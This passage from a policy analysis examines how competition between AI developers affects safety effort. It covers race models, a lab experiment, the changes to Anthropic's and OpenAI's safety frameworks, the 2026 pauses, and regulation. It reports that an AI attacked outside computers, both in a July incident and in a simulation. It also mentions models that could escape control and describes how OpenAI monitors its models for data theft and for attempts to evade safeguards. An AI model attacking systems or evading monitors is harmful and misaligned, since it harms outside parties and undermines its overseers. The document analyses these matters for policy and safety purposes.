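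- **A developer that thinks safety is hard to achieve.** Helping this developer is better if its competitor thinks safety is trivially easy and if only the winner can cause a disaster. If their views are closer, the help can backfire.
- **A developer that thinks a disaster would be very costly.** It is often better to help its less worried competitor. The careful developer won't cut many corners to keep up, while the reckless one can relax a little once it is ahead.

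The last result is surprising and depends on the assumption that reckless developers still want some safety. All of these findings come from solving the model for many sets of values, so they held in the cases tested but are not proven.

Most public compute programmes probably fall outside this model, because the companies they support are far too small to change a race between OpenAI and Google. The results apply more directly to faster permits, cheap power and tax credits for the largest developers. If the safety tax is high, the worst industrial policy would give a close second-place developer just enough help to catch up with the leader.

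Export controls work like a higher compute price for one side. The same reasoning suggests that controls strong enough to take a rival out of the race would let the leader be more careful, while weaker controls might only make the rival take more risks. Jensen and colleagues did not test this case.

In the newer model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, more resources for each firm always bring AGI sooner, but their effect on the danger reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, they can use extra resources for safety as well as speed. UChicago Harris reports that the researchers see merit in limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain, and in a public AI project that puts safety first. Governments mostly do the opposite when they fund start-ups to increase competition, though a start-up that only builds applications doesn't add a competitor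 in the race to AGI.

### How much a common rule could change

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much more slowly laboratories would develop AI if the same rule applied to all of them. The model covers a "takeoff" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three laboratories choose how much of their compute to use to make AI more capable. A fixed 5% goes to safety research, and the rest serves customers.

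Safety knowledge builds up over time and reduces the danger at every later stage. A slower laboratory therefore reaches each stage knowing more about safety, though it also spends longer there. Gan asks how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a laboratory accepts the delay.

Under a common rule, all the laboratories are delayed equally, so none becomes less likely to win the prize. They accept a month's delay if it lowers the cumulative hazard over the whole takeoff by at least 0.25 percentage points, which is the monthly discount rate. A laboratory that races counts only a third of the hazard its own speed adds, which triples the required reduction to 0.75 points. Delay also lowers its chance of winning, which adds another 7.5 points. The laboratory therefore waits a month only if doing so lowers the hazard by about 8.3 points, 33 times as much as under the common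 rule.

| Case | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three laboratories racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Two laboratories racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five laboratories racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

The first row is an assumption rather than a result. Gan takes the 18 months and the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which chose its numbers by judgement. Gan also sets the strength of the contest so that three laboratories choose to put half their compute into capability research. The model therefore isn't evidence that a race would last 18 months or that catastrophe is likely.

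The 69-month figure also depends on the judgement that a period of strict safety rules would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 40%. To match this, Gan assumes that each month of safety research lowers the danger at all later stages by about 8%. If safety research didn't lower the danger, delay would only prolong it, and even a common rule wouldn't slow anyone down.

The direction of Gan's result is more believable than any of its sizes, which change with the starting risk. When Gan starts from a risk of 25%, a common rule cuts it to 3.8%, so coordination still helps, but by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Competition for the prize explains about 65% of the gap in the first case and 44% in this one, averaged over the order in which Gan removes the two causes.

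A laboratory that slows down alone reduces risk much less than a common rule would. If it adopts the rule's pace, its two rivals cut capability research only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The risk falls to 57%, a reduction 27% as large as if the rule bound all three laboratories. UChicago Harris is more hopeful, arguing that a credible commitment by one company should lead competitors to slow down as well. Gan finds that competitors do slow down when the prize is large compared with what each laboratory keeps whether or not it wins. When the prize isn't large by that measure, they may speed up in response to a small act of restraint.

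In the same model, laboratories would also slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their research findings immediately, because none could get ahead. In practice, laboratories publish later and less completely. Publishing everything would also help foreign rivals, an effect Gan leaves out.

Gan applies the model to the White House Accord, which asks companies to audit their safety but doesn't limit their speed, and concludes that the Accord won't slow the race. Suppose the audits led every laboratory to raise its safety share from 5% to 25%. The laboratories would feel safer and raise capability research from 50% to 75% of their compute, so the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the chance would be 4.1%.

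The conclusion about speed follows almost directly from how Gan describes the Accord. Nothing in the Accord's text limits speed, but a real auditor might find a problem that delays a model for months. A fall of 21 percentage points would also be a lot for a one-page voluntary agreement to achieve. The useful warning is that companies may respond to better safety by going faster, as drivers might with better brakes.

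Gan's model shows that competition can reduce the time available for safety work. It can't show whether competition also reduces safety spending, because it holds that spending fixed.

### Whether safety also sells products

In most of these models, safety effort makes a company less likely to win, though it doesn't always have that effect in practice. Jensen and colleagues give the example of self-driving cars, which few people will buy unless they are both capable and safe. In such a market the safety tax could be zero or even negative, and competition would improve safety. They also cite a study in which language models trained to be helpful and harmless improved in similar ways as they got larger.

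That is encouraging for rude or incorrect answers, which customers notice. It applies less to a model that helps one user in a million to make a weapon, or that behaves well until it is capable enough to escape control. Customers can't easily see these dangers, and the harm would also fall on people who never bought the product.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models when firms release AI systems. Two firms each choose between releasing a system now, which reveals whether it is safe, and testing it first. A race to the bottom, in which both release too early, is more likely if the first to release gains a lasting share of the market. It is also more likely the more similar the firms' technologies are, because if one firm's system is safe, its rival's probably is too, so each fears having to compete with a strong rival that released first. A firm may also release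 early simply because it expects the other to.

Fast following could therefore add to the pressure. A model trained on a rival's outputs probably shares some of the rival model's strengths and flaws, and this kind of similarity makes early release more tempting.

But in the same model, firms can also release too late. If firms learn more from a release than from private testing, each may wait to learn from the other's release. Both may then hold back even when they would earn more in total by releasing. As the technology becomes more likely to be unsafe, firms go from releasing too early to waiting too long, and eventually neither wants to release. These results also assume that a firm can withdraw an unsafe system, which it can't do with open weights.

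Choi and colleagues derive a rule for how much of the harm a firm should pay for. The firm's share of the harm should equal its profit as a share of the combined gains to the firm and its customers. If customers gain $2 for each $1 of profit, the firm should pay for a third of the harm. This would align the firms' shared interest with society's, but each firm would still be tempted to go first, so Choi and colleagues also see a case for direct regulation.

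Liability also works less well for the worst outcomes, since a company can't pay damages larger than it is worth. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that in the model of Armstrong and colleagues, a disaster harms every firm equally. In *To regulate or not* (2019), by contrast, the risk falls only on the developers who skip precautions. The first assumption suits a loss of control over AI, while the second suits a faulty product that ruins its maker's reputation, a risk that already gives the maker a good reason to be careful.

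### From companies to countries

Fudenberg and Koh think both of their models may also apply to the United States and China. Unlike a company in these models, which loses only its profits in a disaster, a government also cares about its citizens' lives. Fudenberg and Koh note that firms that counted such losses would find it easier to hold back. But no authority can impose a common rule, a tax or liability on countries, and Jensen and colleagues warn that governments may regulate too little to outcompete each other.

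Enmity may also be greater between countries. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI rather than fall behind a rival. In the two-team model, modest enmity is enough to produce the same result. If the leader takes every precaution and is ahead by 0.2, a runner-up with an enmity above 0.2 will accept a 20% chance of disaster to win. Some governments might even prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. That would mean an enmity above 1, a case that Armstrong and colleagues leave out.

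Supporters of racing often treat the contest between countries as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. An agreement to stop would then need strong enforcement because both sides would want to break it. But if racing is dangerous enough, each side would rather stop as long as the other does. An agreement then mainly has to convince each government that the other is complying, which is much easier than forcing governments to act against their interests.

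Several works argue that countries are closer to the second case. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) accepts much of the racers' outlook, including their focus on national self-interest, but concludes that racing doesn't serve a country well. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) uses a mathematical model to argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. RAND modelled the choice of whether to accelerate AGI and expects incentives to favour acceleration until countries can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the dangers.

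All three depend on whether governments think they could control superintelligence. Evidence that they couldn't would make an agreement easier only if both governments accepted that evidence and each knew that the other did.

A leading country might also share some of its technology with a laggard that agrees to leave the race. Jensen and colleagues describe a model of information-sharing agreements in which the leader gains from such a deal, provided the two aren't too close in the race. The deal would be hard to enforce, because the laggard could take the technology and continue in secret. American policy is nearly the reverse of this deal, since it denies China chips while China keeps racing.

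A government could still bind its own companies without a treaty, but only for as long as they stay ahead of foreign rivals. In Gan's model, a common rule that can delay AI by at most 12 months reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 47%, about two-fifths of the reduction from a rule with no limit on delay. The American lead over China is probably shorter than 12 months, so even a rule that used up the whole lead would reduce the chance by less.

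## What competition has done to safety effort: the evidence

In theory, closely matched rivals will usually take fewer precautions. Researchers have tested this with volunteers in an artificial race. Other evidence comes from AI companies' public record of promises, tests and pauses, and from governments' decisions about which safety rules to keep when companies warn that rules will make them lose the race.

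### An artificial race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired online volunteers and asked each to play a company developing a technology. In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development at the same time. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Choosing Unsafe also earned a player 1.4 more points that round, whatever the rival chose. After five rounds, the game had a 20% chance of ending each round, so it should last nine rounds on average. The player who had gone further by the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

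Each Unsafe choice also added to the player's risk of a setback, which would wipe out everything they had earned in the game. A player who always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version, and a player who chose it half the time faced half that risk. Only players who won or tied could suffer a setback.

The table gives the first player's expected points in a nine-round game, calculated from these rules.

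| First player | Rival | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always Safe | Always Safe | 59 | 59 | 59 |
| Unsafe once | Always Safe | 109 | 103 | 99 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Safe | 109 | 49 | 12 |
| Always Unsafe | Always Unsafe | 61 | 27 | 7 |
| Always Safe | Always Unsafe | 5 | 5 | 5 |

At the two higher risk levels, the players do much better if both stay safe than if both take every risk. But a single Unsafe choice against a careful rival is enough to win the whole prize, so each player is strongly tempted to edge ahead.

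Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people, and their main analysis covers 338 of them. The data supported neither of their two preregistered predictions. People took about as many risks when the maximum chance of a setback was 60% as when it was 90%, and their appetite for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, did not predict how often they chose Unsafe. The rules may explain part of the first result, since a player who chose Unsafe only once faced a setback chance of about 7% in one version and 10% in the other. But players who chose Unsafe in six of the nine rounds faced a chance of 40% or 60%, and they might have been expected to respond to that difference.

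The researchers added the 10% version after the first results surprised them. People chose Unsafe more often in this version than in the other two. One figure caption has this reversed, but the regressions and the discussion support the result as stated here. Each version ran on different dates, so the groups may also have differed in other ways.

The findings most relevant to AI companies come from exploratory analysis. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just chosen it, with odds roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high, depending on the statistical model. This is the most robust result, but it narrowly misses the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057) in the type of analysis that Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered.

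The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that falling behind drives people to take risks, is much weaker. The effect appears after rounds in which both players chose Safe, and it is significant in one version of the full model (p = 0.048) but not in another (p = 0.113). In a simpler version, the effect reverses, with players who were ahead taking slightly more risks.

Some of this effect also comes from the rules. A player who is sure to lose can't suffer a setback, so they can choose Unsafe and earn more points without risk. But an AI accident can ruin a real company even if it is in last place, and can hurt other people too.

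Every participant had a rival, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been more careful without one. The risk fell only on the person who took it, which leaves out the hazard externality, the part of the theory that matters most for AI. The participants were volunteers earning a bonus of at most £5 in about 20 minutes, with no customers, regulators or safety staff to answer to. The experiment makes it more believable that people match a rival's recklessness, but it is weak evidence of how much a company with thousands of employees would do so.

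Fernández Domingos and Han review older experiments on contests that support the same conclusion. People often took more risks when they were unlikely to win or when the winner got most of the prize, though the results varied with the rules and with how earlier contests had gone.

### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic is the clearest case of a company changing its safety policy because of competition. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, it pledged to pause if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. It dropped that pledge on 24 February 2026. One executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

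The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives the same reason, arguing that if one developer paused while others went on without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the pledge because of competition it expected.

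In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) blamed not only competition but also a political climate that favours competitiveness over safety, and tests too crude to show whether a model has crossed a danger threshold. For example, its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can't argue that the risk is low, but the tests don't prove that the risk is high. A company with no rivals would still have had this testing problem.

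The change also removed less than it seems. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams and Freund point out that a footnote in the old policy already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, makes a similar point in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, though he concedes that readers could easily think the old policy was binding. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards, including filters that block requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, but it moved a tougher standard, meant to stop foreign states from stealing model weights, from its own commitments to a list of recommendations for the whole industry.

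Williams and Freund think the change makes it more likely that Anthropic will release a model with unacceptable risks, and they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies. They still prefer the change to a promise that Anthropic wouldn't have kept. The old policy also gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause.

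The remaining pledge depends on how far ahead Anthropic is. If it is about to develop a model that could automate the work of top research teams, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay for as long as it has a significant lead. It will also delay if all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures and it hasn't yet matched them. The two-team model predicts that a leader would do much the same. But American developers are so evenly matched that Anthropic will rarely have clear evidence of a lead, so the first commitment may never apply. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

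In April 2025, OpenAI announced in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that it may adjust its safety requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first have to confirm that the risks had changed, make the adjustment public, and judge that the adjustment didn't meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. The clause shows that OpenAI planned for competitive pressure, but not that it has weakened its safeguards in response.

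AI companies copy their rivals' precautions as well as their shortcuts. Anthropic says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety frameworks within months of its first policy, and Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have done so since 2023. Adopting a written framework costs little, though, so this doesn't show that companies would copy an expensive precaution, such as a long delay.

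### Testing time and safety spending

A company can keep its safety policy but put less work into following it. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* cites reports from the spring of 2025 that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, then in charge of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance".

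He could be right, because time is a poor measure of effort when software can do in an hour what testers once did by hand. In 2024 Anthropic moved from a full assessment every three months to one every six, because it found that its teams were testing often instead of thoroughly. An outsider can't tell whether OpenAI's shorter reviews were worse without knowing what the old reviews caught that the new ones miss.

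Figures on safety spending are rarer still. One of the few is in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), which reports that the company's new monitoring system uses roughly 20% as much compute as the work it monitors. That work is only part of what OpenAI runs. If it took up a quarter of the company's compute, monitoring would add the equivalent of 5% of the total. OpenAI says it won't bill customers for this, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the expense comes out of its margins or research.

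The system starts with detectors that inspect a model's internal activity as it produces each piece of text. Suspicious cases go to slower and more expensive automated investigators, which look for things like data theft or attempts to get around safeguards. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff are supposed to pause the work if they can't confirm within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

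Before the attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI monitored the work it considered riskiest, but not every training run in which a model could use tools. It extended the monitoring within weeks of the attack, so a lack of money probably hadn't prevented it from doing so earlier. OpenAI may have been in a hurry, or it may not have expected a test to go so badly wrong, and the spending figure is consistent with either explanation.

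### The pauses of 2026

According to Semafor, the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind suggested in February that no single AI company could slow down without help from regulators. Six months later, OpenAI slowed some of its work on its own.

Straight after the attack, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools that could reach the internet. It restarted each kind of work once it was satisfied that the work was safe. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the newest models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI says the new security standards "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research".

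Meanwhile OpenAI had found that Astra, its next model, might be able to carry out serious cyberattacks by itself, and slowed its release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported the delay on 7 August. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was the first model to reach the company's "Critical" level for cybersecurity, and said it would be available soon with its most advanced abilities restricted.

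The delay seems to have allowed some real safety work. In OpenAI's own tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation based on the July attack, GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards went after outside targets in 56% of tests, while Astra did so in none. However, OpenAI had an interest in good results just before a launch, and some of the training behind these results began long before the pause.

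On 14 August Anthropic argued in a 186-page report that its most capable models did not require a pause as long as it followed the safeguards described there, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). But on 31 August Anthropic announced that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

OpenAI then held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company also pauses internal training when it needs more time to meet its safety standards, and that these standards slow its releases.

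These decisions are strong evidence that competition leaves some room for caution. OpenAI delayed its most important product while preparing to sell shares to the public, even though its closest rival was saying that no pause was necessary. Companies seem to keep to some minimum level of caution, at least in the weeks after a public disaster.

The pauses are weaker evidence against the milder claim that competition reduces safety effort. OpenAI's biggest changes followed an attack. A company whose AI has broken into someone else's computers has selfish reasons to slow down, including lawsuits, nervous customers and investors who will soon read its prospectus. By Dafoe's definition, precautions that a company needs for its own sake don't test the theory.

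The risk of losing safety staff was another reason for the pause. OpenAI's head of ethics and its head of safety systems left during 2026, along with two former leaders of its safety and alignment teams. Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, told Axios that more researchers would have left if there had been no pause. If he is right, competition for talent pushed OpenAI towards caution, against the pressure from competition for customers.

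It is hard to tell whether OpenAI lost its market position because of the pauses. In late November, Anthropic had the best American score on Artificial Analysis's index. But Anthropic had paused some of its work too, and the two companies were close enough that they could have changed places anyway. The period when one company had publicly paused and the other said it had no need to lasted about two weeks, too short for many business customers to change suppliers.

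A pause of a few weeks probably does a company little harm if its main rival soon slows down too. No company has tried a long pause alone. Freedman expects the length of these efforts to depend on market pressure and on how hard it is for a company to check whether its models are aligned. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, thinks companies should aim for enough time to meet reasonable safety standards rather than a fixed delay. A regulator would find that harder to enforce than a set number of months, but it would avoid rewarding companies that simply wait.

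### Whether caution attracts customers

If customers prefer careful companies, competition should increase safety effort. The best-known case began in early 2026, when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. The Defense Department cut its use of Claude and labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced a deal to supply models for classified networks, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*. Over the following days, Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store charts.

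Anthropic lost one very large customer and gained many small ones. The Pentagon got AI from OpenAI instead, which shows how quickly a rival can undo the effect of a refusal. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its agreement with the Pentagon allows many military uses.

The surge in downloads is weak evidence that safety attracts customers. Downloads don't show how many people stayed or paid, and Anthropic was getting heavy news coverage that week. People may also have admired it for publicly refusing the government, which has little to do with testing a model for dangerous abilities and is much easier for customers to see.

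Safeguards can also make a product worse. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity, and expected them to disrupt work more at launch than it ultimately wants. A customer whose program stops halfway through a long task has a reason to try a competitor with looser checks. For AI agents, the commercial effect of safety probably depends on false alarms at least as much as on reputation.

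### Europe's delay and the American state laws

Companies have long told governments that regulation would make them lose the race, and Abiri collects examples. In March 2025 OpenAI warned American officials of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Two years earlier its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said the company might leave the EU if it couldn't comply with the rules there.

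The EU later postponed most of the extra duties that its AI Act puts on "high-risk" systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. These duties were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but a law that entered into force six days earlier moved them to December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into products such as machinery, according to the National Law Review. The European Commission had presented the delay as part of a programme to make European companies more competitive by simplifying rules.

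It also had a practical argument for delay, because the technical standards companies needed to comply weren't ready. A government with no interest in competitiveness might have postponed the duties for that reason alone, though perhaps not for so long. The same law added bans on AI-generated child sexual abuse material and intimate images, so the EU was tightening some rules while it delayed others.

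The delay to the high-risk duties is also weak evidence about frontier safety. Those duties mostly concern how businesses use AI on people, while a different part of the AI Act covers the developers of the most powerful models. These developers follow a code of practice under which they publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, and the EU didn't postpone that code.

California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law on frontier AI, even though the White House has tried to override such state laws. Anthropic says the California and New York laws require developers to create and publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risks, much like the voluntary frameworks. California also requires regular reports on catastrophic risk. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

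The argument about competitiveness doesn't always prevent safety laws, but it may have influenced what they contain. In 2024 California's governor vetoed a much stricter bill, which would have required large developers to be able to shut their models down and to hire outside auditors. The law he signed a year later relies mainly on disclosure. A state that wants to protect its AI industry can accept disclosure requirements more easily than a rule that might stop a release.

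Voluntary promises also made these laws easier to pass, since legislators could ask every large developer to do what several already did. This is the best evidence for Anthropic's hope of a "race to the top". But Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that the companies had stalled broad regulation for years and so created the race they now complain about. Both accounts could be true if companies welcomed disclosure rules while opposing stronger ones.

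### What the rules cost

When the European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it estimated that complying would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth about €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for verification. That is about 4% of the system's value, or up to 9% with verification, which could matter to a small company with thin profits. The Commission also had an interest in a low estimate.

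Compliance costs are a very different share of revenue for frontier developers. California's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Suppose a company just above that line hired 20 people to comply, at $250,000 each. That would cost $5 million, or about 1% of its revenue. For a company with $20 billion in revenue, the same team would cost 0.025%.

The real cost may be smaller, because these companies already do much of what the laws require. OpenAI meets California's law and the EU's code with a document that applies parts of its existing Preparedness Framework. Costs this small can't decide a race between countries. But they are small because the laws require little, so stronger rules might not be cheap.

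A stronger rule would burden companies more through delay than through expense. OpenAI could easily afford the engineers it needed in August, but it couldn't use money to make up for the weeks of delayed research. A common rule would at least delay its domestic rivals too, though not its foreign ones.

### Separating competition from everything else

Competition's effect on safety effort is hard to isolate because nobody can observe the same company at the same moment with and without rivals. Comparing a company with its own past doesn't solve the problem, because while competition became fiercer between 2023 and 2026, models also became more dangerous, tests became harder to interpret, American politics turned against regulation, and companies had far more money to spend, including on safety.

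Competition also brought in much of that money. Investors put billions into AI companies partly because they hope to back the winner, and some of that investment pays for safety research. A developer without rivals might feel less pressure to cut corners but still employ fewer safety researchers, because it would have a smaller budget. Competition could therefore increase total safety spending while reducing safety's share of all spending.

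Companies' explanations can't settle the matter either. Executives have reason to blame competitors when they want to drop an expensive commitment, and to take credit for being responsible when they have to delay a faulty product. Statements that go against the speaker's interest, such as Anthropic's admission that the situation it feared hadn't arisen yet, are the most believable.

The evidence supports only fairly narrow conclusions. One leading developer withdrew a promise and another made its safeguards adjustable, partly because they expected competition. Both still slowed down after serious incidents. Companies probably do less safety work than they would without rivals, but this is inferred from theory and the effect hasn't been measured.

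Better data could narrow this down:

- **Testing records.** Developers could report how many days, staff and computing hours they spend testing each model. If testing shrinks just after a rival's release, and the models are about equally capable, competition is the probable cause.
- **Safety spending under one definition.** Companies could report the share of compute and staff that works on safety, with an auditor to check what they include. Otherwise a company could raise its figure by relabelling ordinary quality control. Williams and Freund suggest going further, with a commitment to minimum staffing or investment.
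- **Requests for delay.** Evaluators inside each company could record when safety staff ask for more time, whether they get it, and what reason managers give. A refusal that cites a competitor's launch date would be the most direct evidence available.
- **Sales around each pause.** Monthly figures on customers and revenue would show whether buyers leave a company that slows down, and whether they come back.
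- **Experiments with a control group.** Researchers could repeat the race with some players who have no rival, some who know when a rival has stopped, and some whose accidents also hurt others. Recruiting people who work at AI companies would help too.

Developers already hold most of this information. Signatories of the White House Accord have promised to hire outside auditors, who could collect the testing and spending figures in a common format. But the Accord is voluntary, so the companies would have to agree to this too, and the company that spends least on safety has the least reason to agree.
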